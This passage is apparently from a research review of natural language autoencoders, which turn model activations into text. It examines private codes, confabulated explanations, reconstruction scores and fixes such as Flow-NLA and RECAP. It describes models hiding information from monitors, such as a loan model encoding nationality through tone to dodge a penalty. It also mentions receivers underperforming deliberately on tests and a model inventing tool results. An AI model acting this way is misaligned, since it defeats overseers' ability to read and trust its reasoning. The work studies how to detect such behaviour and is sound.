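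A sentinel can also work out a code. In the coin-flip experiment, when the researchers made the sentinel reason for longer about the text, it stated the meaning of the codewords more often and the gap shrank. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. The gap was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, perhaps because models can more easily read encodings from related models. If the sentinel comes from the same family as the verbaliser, the gap could therefore understate how much a person would miss.

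The result also depends on the task. When the researchers shifted each letter in some reasoning about maths problems thirteen places along the alphabet, the numbers stayed readable, so the gap was near zero for finding the answer but large for detecting remarks about being tested. Reconstruction error has a similar weakness as a task, because it averages over the whole activation and a code for one small but important fact might hardly change it.

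A message can convey information covertly even when the gap is zero. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted. When the researchers penalised any mention of nationality, the model learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh ones in a positive tone. Its decisions were right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a rule based on income and expenses. An untrained sentinel predicted the decisions from the summaries just as well, so there was no positive gap. Similarly, an NLA could make false claims in a pattern that any language model would pick up, and these claims would mislead people without counting as steganography.

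The measure is only as accurate as the estimate of each reader's best score. The gap looks too large if the sentinel performs below its ability, and too small if the receiver does. A receiver that recognises the test could also underperform deliberately.

On the other hand, the measure avoids a problem with paraphrase tests, whose results depend on the paraphraser as well as the message. A paraphraser can leave a code intact or remove legitimate content, while the comparison between readers uses the original text. The measure also suits NLAs because auditors can save an explanation, give it to any reconstructor and score the result immediately, without acting on the explanation.

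### From toy pairs to released ones

The toy results show that ordinary training can produce private codes in readable English, but the toy world made them easy to form. Every explanation named an activity and an ending that the activation did not contain. Each slot had eight possible words, so the two together could carry 6 bits. The verbaliser also had few ways to add accurate information, because its explanations covered only five facts. A released NLA writes longer and freer text, so it can often reduce its error by describing more of what the activation does contain.

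These codes did not need long training. Dingeto also trained an NLA on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. After a warm start and two rounds of rejection sampling, only 6% of the words the NLA listed as present in the text were there, but 48% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02 and 15% at 0.10. This shows that a reconstructor can quickly come to rely on false words, even outside an invented world. It doesn't show how much of the wording was private, because the flips used the pair's own reconstructor.

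Released NLAs have had much more training than this, yet rewriting tests on them found little sign of a code. The amount of training may therefore matter less than how much an explanation has to include beyond what the activation determines. But the two cases also differ in model size and training method, among other things, and the tests on released NLAs were better at finding codes in wording than codes in the choice of claims.

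More training could still change the result. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and once a verbaliser has described what it easily can, a code may become the easiest way to explain more of the rest. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their evaluations improved early in training, but some later got worse. A code may have caused the later decline, but so may the general loss of writing quality.

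According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in an earlier team's version of the loan experiment first relied on tone, which other models could read, and switched to a private code only after substantially more reinforcement learning. Developers who continue training an NLA would therefore need to keep repeating these tests.

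## Checking whether the reports are true

An NLA with no private code can still write false explanations. The pair may use every word in its ordinary sense and yet claim that a text mentions a king who does not appear in it, or that the target model is planning to lie when it isn't. Anyone relying on an explanation therefore has to keep three properties apart:

- a partner can rebuild the activation from it
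- its claims are true of the text that the target model was reading
- its claims are true of the model's own processing, such as what it expects, plans or relies on

Suppose a model is reading a page of Korean court records. According to the explanation, the page concerns the Joseon dynasty and quotes King Jungjong, and the model is about to write the dynasty's name. Anyone with the page can check the subject and the quotation, but not what the model is about to write. Claims of that last kind are the main reason to build an NLA. The FVE measures only how well the partner rebuilds the activation.

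### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld illustrate the difference with an explanation that makes two claims: that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation. In that case, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

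They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, in which researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap tested a prediction that would probably have failed if the feature had not stood for Texas, whereas a reconstruction score involves no prediction about what the model will do.

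The deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to count against this argument, because removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims about a text are, on average, closer to it in meaning than false ones. Removing related false claims also hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones, which closeness in meaning explains better than truth does. The test also covered only claims about the text.

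Psychologists have found that people can also give fluent reports that are wrong. In one experiment, people looked at photos of two faces and chose the more attractive one, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photo. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The experimenters knew these reasons were wrong only because they had a separate record of the choice.

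### The relabelling proof

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï proved that a reconstruction score cannot guarantee that a reader will learn anything true. Let V be the verbaliser and R the reconstructor. Let σ be a rule that replaces every possible text with another, never using the same replacement twice, so that σ⁻¹ can undo it. Now build a second pair. Its verbaliser writes σ(z) wherever the original would have written z, and its reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ before working as the original did. Then

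(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The two pairs rebuild exactly the same activations, so they have the same FVE, cosine similarity and any other score that compares original activations with rebuilt ones. But people read different texts from each pair. In the vault, σ could swap "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is gone" wherever they occur. If every report about the diamond was true before the swap, every one would be false after it, and the scores would be the same. The same rule could also swap two claims about what the model intends.

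A reader of the relabelled explanations does exactly as well as a reader of the originals who interprets each text z as σ(z). So how much a reader learns depends on whether the reader and the pair give words the same meaning, and the reconstruction score contains no information about that.

Like the proofs about contrast-consistent search, this one shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training will find them. Denamganaï notes that reconstruction and usefulness could still be correlated among the NLAs that people train. The proof also leaves out the KL penalty, which relabelling would usually change. Experiments are therefore needed to show how far people can trust trained NLAs.

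### Telling a true account from a near miss

Denamganaï tested this with line-ups, using the NLAs that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on ordinary chat conversations, 96 for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. The NLA explained a single activation near the end of each conversation. A language model that had read the conversation wrote a short true account of one aspect of it, such as its topic or what the user asked for. The same model then wrote up to eight altered versions by changing one or two claims, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model had to pick out the true account using only the NLA explanation.

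The score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. Some line-ups partly give themselves away, because every rival is an edit of the same sentence. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with an explanation from the wrong conversation, which gives a floor, and measured how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right explanation covered:

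gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With Qwen's explanations, the reader scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. In an easier version, the rival accounts were true accounts of other conversations, so the reader only had to recognise which conversation the explanation came from.

| What the reader used | Score at recognising the conversation | Gain on near misses | Gain with the true account paraphrased |
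|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 0.97 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| The NLA explanation | 0.86 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The explanation, compared through the NLA's reconstructor | 0.79 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| The activation, through a linear probe | 0.86 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

*Denamganaï's results for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model did the reading in the first two rows. The 2.0% and 4.9% are too small to distinguish from zero.*

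In the third row, the reconstructor turned the explanation and each account into activations, and the test picked the account whose activation was closest to the explanation's. The reconstructor's gain nearly vanished when a paraphrase replaced the true account, so it had mostly responded to wording. The language model kept its small gain with the paraphrase. The language model did better with Gemma's explanations, at about 25%, but still far worse than with the conversation.

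An explanation can therefore identify the right conversation and still leave a reader almost unable to reject a false account of it. Chalnev's NLA had shown the same weakness when it described Sarah's marbles instead of Alice's apples.

The near-perfect result for the conversation itself is partly built in, because Denamganaï had discarded rivals that a model reading the conversation could not reject. It is also no surprise that the conversation did best. If the text settles a fact Y, then

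I(Y; explanation) ≤ I(Y; activation) ≤ I(Y; text)

where I is mutual information. The size of the gap is more informative, but the verbaliser may not be to blame for all of it. The probe did badly too, so a single activation may not contain many of these details in an accessible form. Auditors usually read explanations of many tokens, which this experiment did not test.

Private codes do not explain the gap either. Gemma's reconstructor had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, but its gain from Qwen's explanations was within 0.3 percentage points of that of Qwen's own reconstructor. Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more from Gemma's explanations than Qwen's reconstructor did, which suggests that Gemma's verbaliser and reconstructor share some conventions. But that advantage reversed when the true account was a paraphrase, and readers had trouble with near misses for both NLAs.

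Other ways of turning an activation into text did no better. Replacing the explanation with a Gemma activation oracle's answer to "Describe this text." gave a gain of 19%. The oracle had not been trained on this question or on the layer it read, so a more specific question might have worked better.

### How many claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted the false claims in explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA, using the same checking method as in their deletion test. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people, places or works, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, the explanation for a text about Korean historical records cited a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the text did not mention.

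The proportion of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. Claims that recurred in the explanations of the last ten tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once, which supports the researchers' practice of reading for repeated themes. But these repeated claims don't independently confirm each other, because the same verbaliser produces them from similar activations.

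A small NLA's claims can be far less plausible at a similar reconstruction score. In the experiment with deliberately false warm-start descriptions, the falsely started NLA almost matched the ordinary one's FVE, but Denamganaï reports that a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's. Reinforcement learning for reconstruction had done little to correct the false start, raising that NLA's share of plausible claims from just 0.08%, and had made the ordinary NLA worse, lowering its share from 21%.

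In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked this decline through training. They trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B with the standard method. One judge labelled each claim as supported by the text, contradicted by it or unsupported, and another counted faults in the writing. The researchers combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing faults into one index, which rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus).

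Two quantities that both increase during training will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Lek and colleagues left open whether better reconstruction necessarily increases confabulation. Their result also differs from the flat rate that Anthropic reported for its much larger models. But it does show that reconstruction training doesn't reliably remove false claims.

The same explanations became more useful in another way. Take the sentences "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book does not help anyone answer "Who lent the book?" Lek and colleagues measured how much more probable a reader found the right answer with the sentence's own explanation than with the explanation of its near twin:

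separation = ln [p(right answer | own explanation) / p(right answer | twin's explanation)]

Across a range of such questions, the separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred steps. A separation of 1 nat means the right answer is 2.7 times as probable with the right explanation, and 2 nats means 7.4 times. They found the same mixture of useful information and false detail in the NLAs that Anthropic released.

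| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct answers about the text's properties | True continuation picked out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

*Results of Lek and colleagues for Anthropic's released NLAs. The reader answered from the explanation alone.*

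One of their examples shows how both can be true at once. A text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the man's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation said that the text was giving someone's real name, but it gave three invented names. Knowing that a real name is being given is enough to predict roughly how the text would continue.

The share of unsupported claims probably overstates how often explanations are wrong about the model. The judge compared claims only with the text, so a correct statement about something the model expected but had not yet written could count as unsupported.

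### Recovering the text and answering from it

A claim can be true of the text without describing what the model did with it. A verbaliser might recover the text from the activation and then infer the claim from it, as anyone who had the text could.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this objection in experiments first published in 2025, before NLAs existed. They studied two older ways of reading activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of a language model alongside a prompt and needs no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the copy to answer questions about activations, as activation oracles do.

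The first tests used questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as which currency a country uses. LIT answered 64% correctly on average when it read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, and Patchscopes answered 38%. The same Llama model answered 64% correctly from the text and the question, without activations. Ministral-8B, given only the text and the question, scored higher than either method did with its activations.

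The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. When they gave an ordinary Llama model only this reconstructed text, it again averaged 64% accuracy. LIT's score on these questions therefore can't show that it does more than recover the text, although it may work in some other way.

A better test needs facts that the target model has learned and the reader has not. Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and other attributes. In one version, the attributes were fictional too. The target had learned these facts, but neither LIT nor Patchscopes produced a single correct answer from its activations. In another version, the researchers shuffled real attributes so that they no longer fitted the stereotypes suggested by people's names. The readers' answers then matched the stereotypes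 better than they matched what the target had learned.

They also did the reverse, teaching the fictional facts to the reader but not to the target. A faithful reader should have had nothing to report, but LIT gave the "right" answer 27% of the time on average. When both models had learned such facts, the average was 24%. Guessing accounts for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but whether the target had learned such facts made no visible difference.

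The objection is serious for NLAs because the verbaliser shares the target's knowledge, as it did in the audit of the deliberately misaligned model. Denamganaï also cites Audrey Anurin, who found that released NLAs mostly summarise the text they have read.

But the failures found in 2025 do not apply to every later reader. The activation oracles described earlier correctly answered some questions about invented people, and the secret-word experiment by Torrielli and colleagues ruled out both the text and the verbaliser's own knowledge as explanations for its answers.

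A benchmark by Blank and colleagues, which Denamganaï discusses, tests whether explanations mention an intermediate step of the model's computation. To complete "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is", a model has to get from 26 to iron, and then to "Fe". The NLA explanations included many of these steps, but nearly every explanation also contained a claim that contradicted the context. A language model given only the prompt also did well, because it could work out the missing step.

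### Naming what the model cannot say

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model uses but can't report when asked. They chose the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. Each could help a model predict the next word, but developers probably don't train assistants to name it. The documents were already labeled with these facts, so the researchers could check the answers.

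They asked Qwen3-8B about each attribute in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or only NLA explanations of four to eight activations taken from random places in the document. With almost every wording, it answered more accurately from the explanations than from the document.

This is close to the original aim of eliciting latent knowledge, since the reports contained something that the model did not state when given the document itself. The source of the improvement is less clear. The verbaliser was warm-started on descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to comment on a text's style and period. It could also have recovered parts of the text and drawn its own conclusions. However, scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, after training on Claude's descriptions had ended.

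The explanations were also not the only source of the information. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was considerably more accurate than Qwen when it read only the documents. An auditor with access to such a model would have learned more by giving it the text. The NLA would be more valuable for a target stronger than any model the auditor trusts to read the text, as in the vault example. Nobody can test that case in the same way, because there would be no reliable labels.

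Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations of the invented text described it as mock or fake, although Qwen had presented it as real. The judge raised a false alarm on about 1% of transcripts without an invented result. The results varied too much between training runs to be useful for comparing NLAs.

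### Why the model gave its answer

A reader can read an entire conversation and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers can sometimes find out by changing the conversation and running the model again.

Denamganaï did this with multiple-choice questions. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B answers B when it gets no hint. If a prompt says that a professor favours D and the model switches to D, the hint changed its answer. If the prompt says the professor favours B and the model still answers B, the hint didn't change its answer. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the suggested letter, so the run without a hint is needed to tell the two cases apart. Other prompts gave the hint as metadata, as part of a supposedly hidden grading program, or as information from unauthorised access.

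Every hint that changed an answer pointed to a wrong option, whereas the others pointed to the model's own answer, which was usually right. A reader who knew the subject but nothing about the model could therefore guess that a hint had changed the answer whenever the option it suggested was wrong. To remove this shortcut, Denamganaï also scored the tests on sets where every hint pointed to a wrong option.

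Readers of the NLA explanations gained no more than 8% on any set, for either model. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The verbaliser instead described the question and the fact that an answer was due. Yet a linear probe showed that the activations contained the information. It separated the two kinds of case with an AUC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. On one set of questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint, where the shortcut fails, the probe reached 0.84.

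This shows a failure of the verbaliser more clearly than the near-miss test does, because the probe shows that there was information to report. But the result covers only one token position, and explanations of the tokens in the hint might have mentioned that information.

Bazzani and Mossing built a related test for Qwen3-8B. The model answered 31 questions in a row. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. When the model chose a wrong answer, the researchers removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then read the explanation of the activation at the final square and tried to tell whether the square had misled the model. An earlier test by Anthropic also used black squares, but the question was whether they marked correct answers, which anyone can find out from the text.

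Scores on the new test improved during the first 100 training steps and then stayed about the same, whatever the researchers changed in the NLA. They suggested this might be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. But Denamganaï used a probe to find such information in two other models with different hints, so a lack of it can't be the whole explanation in general.

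Another possibility is that the information is present but barely helps reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing saw signs of this elsewhere. Explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and how the model had solved a maths problem, even as the reconstruction reward kept rising. When length is limited, a verbaliser may drop a useful observation to make room for words that improve reconstruction more.

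### What the test-awareness evidence establishes

The best evidence that NLA explanations describe a model's processing is still Anthropic's work on models' unspoken awareness of being tested. It compared evaluations with ordinary use, steered with unsteered activations, and original with more realistic prompts, and these comparisons differ in strength. Explanations could mention testing more often in evaluations because of the text alone, since they sometimes named the benchmark a problem came from, which a well-read person might also recognise. For the steering experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtracted the activations for a matched prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding this difference made explanations mention testing more often, even on question sets where the model never wrote about a test. The verbaliser can evidently report the idea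 when researchers add it to the activations, but this does not show that a mention without steering reflects a suspicion the model already had.

More realistic prompts come closer to showing that, because they change the situation without editing the activations. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation might represent only that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. Mentions of testing would then fall in the same way even if the model had no belief about being tested. They raise a similar objection to the experiment with odd and even numbers, where the edited activation might have acted as an added instruction instead of changing a belief.

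This distinction matters little to a developer who uses the measure to find which evaluations look artificial to a model. It matters more if the developer wants to conclude that the model behaved well because it believed it was being tested.

Asking the model directly also has problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pointed out that a follow-up question lets the model reconsider the entire conversation, and may prompt a suspicion it did not have when it acted. The model could also lie. They speculated that a verbaliser given only one activation is less able to make further inferences, and may report honestly even when the target model would not. The text inversion results give some reason to doubt that a single activation prevents such inferences.

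Šekrst and Geld also question Anthropic's advice to treat explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. Researchers could confirm the cause of the Russian replies because the faulty training data existed. They may have nothing comparable to look for when checking for a hidden intention in a deployed model.

Denamganaï proposes creating the internal state deliberately. Researchers could give a model the same text while steering it towards one of two dispositions, then ask readers to identify the disposition from the verbaliser's explanations. Since the text would be the same in both cases, readers could do better than chance only if the explanations contained information from the activations. The researchers would need to check separately that the steering had produced the intended disposition, for example by judging how the model continues the text. They would also need to check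 that the altered activations still resembled those the verbaliser was trained on.

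## Changing what is rewarded or which model is trained

Reconstruction training rewards a verbaliser for helping its partner, whether or not its claims are true. The most direct fix is to add a reward for true claims.

### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried this on three NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had already completed 500 steps of reinforcement learning. For 50 more steps, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a judge. It read the text up to the chosen position, four short continuations of that text and several candidate explanations, then gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9. The researchers added

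β(s − 5)/4

to the reconstruction reward, with β chosen so that the judge's scores accounted for about half the variance of the total.

The continuations let the judge check predictions as well as descriptions. If an explanation includes the prediction that a dynasty's name comes next, the judge can look for the name in the continuations.

Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and only one of the other evaluations got clearly worse. In that test, researchers add a concept to the target model's activations and check whether the explanations mention it, which they did less often after the extra training. A verbaliser that has learned to stick to what the text supports might well leave out the concept, because it is in the activations but not in the text. However, the explanations remained about as good at revealing a secret word that the target model had learned not to say,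 and that word is also missing from the text.

Choosing among finished explanations takes less compute than training but achieves less. When Dingeto had a judge pick the most truthful of five explanations from the NLA released for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%, because truthful explanations were too rare among the samples.

### Why longer supervision made reports vague

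Bazzani and Mossing had first penalised false claims throughout training. False claims became rarer, apparently because the explanations became vaguer and more hedged. For example, one text announced an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Loyola in Chicago, while the supervised one described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

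Penalising wrong claims can favour vague ones. Suppose a correct specific claim scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and a vague one scores nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text supported 28% of an NLA's claims about named people, places and works. At that rate, naming something loses 0.44 points on average, so the verbaliser does better by naming nothing. Specific claims score better than vague ones only if more than half of them are right, and the verbaliser may never reach that level if the activation does not contain the names.

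The judge's instructions for the short final phase gave almost no credit for vague statements, but a vague statement still scored better than one that lost credit. Keeping the phase short limited the damage, and vagueness as rated by Opus 4.8 rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

A verbaliser can also be accurate by copying the text. In a separate experiment without the judge, Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbaliser activations from twelve consecutive positions. Its longest quotations from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last twelve tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the complete NLA. Copying did not seem to harm the auditing scores, but a quotation can score well with both the judge and the reconstructor without showing a reader anything about what the model did with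 the text.

### Claims the judge cannot check

Under the judge's instructions, claims about an author's intentions or the model's inner state neither raise nor lower the score, but they probably reduce the reward in practice. An explanation can have at most 150 tokens, so an uncheckable claim takes up space that a checkable one could use to earn reward. The judge must also give the lowest score to explanations that are mostly invented, wrong or uncheckable. The reward may therefore discourage claims about the model's inner state, but it gives the verbaliser no reason to make them true.

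Adding the judge restores L_answers, the part of the contest objective that NLA training leaves out, and also brings back the original labelling problem. The judge has only the information that someone could get from the text and its continuations, so in the vault example it would reward a human simulator more than an honest reporter.

Developers could base the reward only on checkable claims and hope that honesty about those carries over to uncheckable ones. Little available evidence supports this. In Bazzani and Mossing's black-square test, adding the judge did not help explanations reveal whether the square had misled the model, although the activations may have contained little information about that.

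### What an average leaves out

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction reward instead, without using a judge. They began with a kind of information that the usual reward ignores.

Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1 that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. An explanation that the arrow is horizontal rules out two of the four directions, which is 1 bit of information, but it does not help a reconstructor that has to guess a single arrow:

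- Without the explanation, a guess of "right" has a squared error of 0, 4, 2 or 2, which averages 2.
- With the explanation, the same guess has an error of 0 or 4, which also averages 2.

In general, when activations and guesses all have length 1, the lowest average error that an explanation z allows is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that z could describe. Right and left average to zero, and so do all four directions together. The reward therefore does not distinguish the helpful explanation from an empty one.

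Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation:

x = a h + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here h is the activation, ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of each the copy contains. The reconstructor has to separate the two, and the verbaliser receives a higher reward when its explanation makes this easier.

In one of the paper's examples, the true arrow points right, to (1, 0), but noise moves the observed point to (0.55, 0.5) after rescaling. This point is almost as close to the upward arrow as to the true one. Without an explanation, the best estimate lies between the two arrows and has a squared error of about 0.44. With an explanation that rules out the vertical arrows, the error falls to about 0.01.

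The reward combines the errors over a range of noise levels, from almost pure noise to an almost clean copy. An explanation makes little difference at either end, because a clean copy already reveals the activation and the best guess from pure noise is just the average. For Qwen2.5-7B, the middle half of the range accounted for about 96% of the variance used to rank competing explanations. With the weighting the researchers chose, the total approximates how probable the explanation makes the activation, measured in nats. In the example with four arrows, the reward for "horizontal" is about 0.69 nats, equal to the 1 bit it conveys.

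### What Flow-NLA improved

Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with the standard method on three models. One language model graded all the explanations.

| Target model | Training | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing faults per explanation | Correct answers about the text's properties | Score for predicting the type of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% | 74.9 |
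| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% | 82.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% | 73.6 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% | 69.6 |

*Results of Lek and colleagues. The last column measures, out of 100, how well a reader of the explanation predicted whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.*

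Flow-NLA produced a share of unsupported or contradicted claims 9 to 17 percentage points lower than standard training did. Most of this difference arose because standard training raised the share of unsupported claims by up to 11 points from its level after the warm start, while Flow-NLA kept it near or below that level. More than 60% of Flow-NLA's claims were still unsupported or contradicted. Its explanations were about as useful for answering questions about the text, but somewhat less useful for predicting the type of reply for two of the three models.

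The theory shows that the new reward counts more kinds of information, but not that it favours true statements, so it doesn't explain this improvement. Lek and colleagues acknowledged that the reward may still favour unsupported wording. Denamganaï's relabelling proof applies here too, since the reconstructor can undo the relabelling before it removes the noise. Counting more kinds of information could also increase the reward for using a private code. The comparison measured usefulness, support and writing quality but did not test for codes.

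### Two repairs that failed

The verbaliser cannot recover a fact that the activation does not contain, however it is rewarded. In Dingeto's audit of the released NLA, many specific claims seemed to concern such facts, so Dingeto also tried changing the target model.

Dingeto trained the target model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions. If the two matched, an explanation good enough to rebuild the activation would seem to capture everything in it. But an activation can also move closer to its reconstruction by losing whatever the reconstruction leaves out. For example, if the reconstruction preserves the forest in a story but loses the compass, the activation can match it more closely by losing the compass too. At every training strength tested, facts that probes had been able to read were removed. Newly fitted probes could not recover them, so the facts had not just moved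 to another part of the activation. The target model still predicted text as well as before, so its ordinary performance did not reveal the loss.

Another attempt left the target model unchanged and rewarded the verbaliser for grounded clauses, meaning those the reconstruction depended on. The score improved, but an independent audit found no real change in the share of grounded claims, which went from 2.1% to 2.5% or 2.0%, depending on the training method. The verbaliser had merged and rearranged sentences, which changed the units that the score counted. Even a real increase in grounded claims would not have ensured truthful reports, since the reconstruction can also depend on a private code.

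### Keeping chosen facts readable

Dingeto's third method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains the target model to keep chosen facts readable. It adds linear heads, which are like linear probes except that they train together with the model:

loss = L_LM + w × L_heads

L_LM is the model's usual loss for predicting text. L_heads is the heads' error in reading the chosen facts from an activation, and w is the weight on that error. Training adjusts both the model and the heads so that a linear reader can find the facts.

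The correct answers come from outside the model, so the model cannot lower the heads' error by simplifying its activations to match a poor reconstruction. The heads also read the activation directly, so there is no text in which to hide a code. They could still adapt to the model in ways that no other reader shares, so Dingeto measured readability with new probes that were not used in the training.

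The method worked almost perfectly in the toy world of short stories and marketplace scenes. New probes could read every chosen fact in all five runs. New NLAs trained on these models almost always stated the chosen facts truthfully, and no run developed a private code. In the story about Mia, the explanation correctly had her in a forest with a compass. The ending was still made up, with Mia finding an acorn rather than the bead in the original story, but changing "acorn" did not affect the reconstruction.

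Choosing only one of the facts was also enough to prevent codes in the single run that tested it. Dingeto had expected the codes to move to the remaining facts and did not identify why this didn't happen.

### Results and costs on ordinary text

RECAP worsens next-token prediction, as measured by the increase in L_LM, the average surprisal of the correct next token in nats per token. An increase of 0.01 nats makes that token about 1% less probable on average. In the toy world, L_LM increased by 0.001 nats.

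Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M on ordinary text. The heads had to detect whether each word on a chosen list had appeared in the last 64 tokens.

| Words on the list | Increase in loss (nats per token) | Drop in the probability of the correct token | AUC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 64 | 0.010 | 1% | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 0.14–0.20 | 13–18% | 0.97–0.99 |

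*Dingeto's results for Pythia-160M, with the drop in probability calculated from the increase in loss.*

The harm from using 64 words was too small to distinguish from zero. The harm from using 512 words was much larger, but those runs also gave the heads ten times as much weight, so the number of words may not account for the whole difference. An earlier version with 512 words made nothing readable. Each word was so rare that the heads could get a low error by always answering "absent", so Dingeto had to give more weight to the cases where a word was present.

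The NLAs improved less than the probes. For the model trained with 64 chosen words, 44% of the words that a new verbaliser listed were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. A probe that found as many of the words was right about 80% of the time. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed this gap. The share of grounded words still exceeded the share of true ones by 33 percentage points, down from 42, so some false wording still affected the reconstruction, unlike in the toy world.

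An auditor would therefore do better to check the explanation with the probe. To test this, Dingeto replaced true words in explanations with words that were not in the text, choosing the replacements that gave the best reconstruction scores. These lies lowered the score 87% less than random ones did, so the score was little help in detecting them. The probe still distinguished true words from lies with an AUC of 0.95, while on the model without RECAP it did no better than chance.

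### The need to name facts in advance

The protection covers only the facts on the list. For the next 64 most common words, the probe did no better than one for the ordinary model. An NLA may mention something nobody thought to ask about, such as the Russian replies that led Anthropic to its faulty training data, but RECAP requires someone to think of the question before training begins.

A fact that a probe can read from a model's activations may also have little effect on the model's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the part of the activation where the chosen content was readable, the model's behaviour hardly changed. A model could keep a fact readable to the probe while other computation determines its behaviour.

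Developers also have to keep using the heads during later training. Without them, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps. Using them on every tenth step preserved about half of the advantage in detecting chosen words. This worked better for a second kind of head, which identified the token eight positions back. New probes for that task were 89% accurate, compared with 99% before the extra training.

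### The requirement to stay competitive

RECAP changes the predictor, a kind of solution that was unpopular when ARC ran its contest in 2022. Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that would need only slightly more computation than training the same AI without any concern for safety. They worried that if powerful but incomprehensible systems worked very well, someone would have a strong incentive to use them despite the risks, and a safety method that needed much more computation would leave that incentive in place.

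Participants in discussions of the contest often took this to mean that the predictor's training had to stay the same. Changing how the reporter is trained adds relatively little compute. If training it takes a tenth as much compute as training the predictor, doubling that adds only another tenth of the predictor's compute. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts could add far more, because the model that predicts best might not use them.

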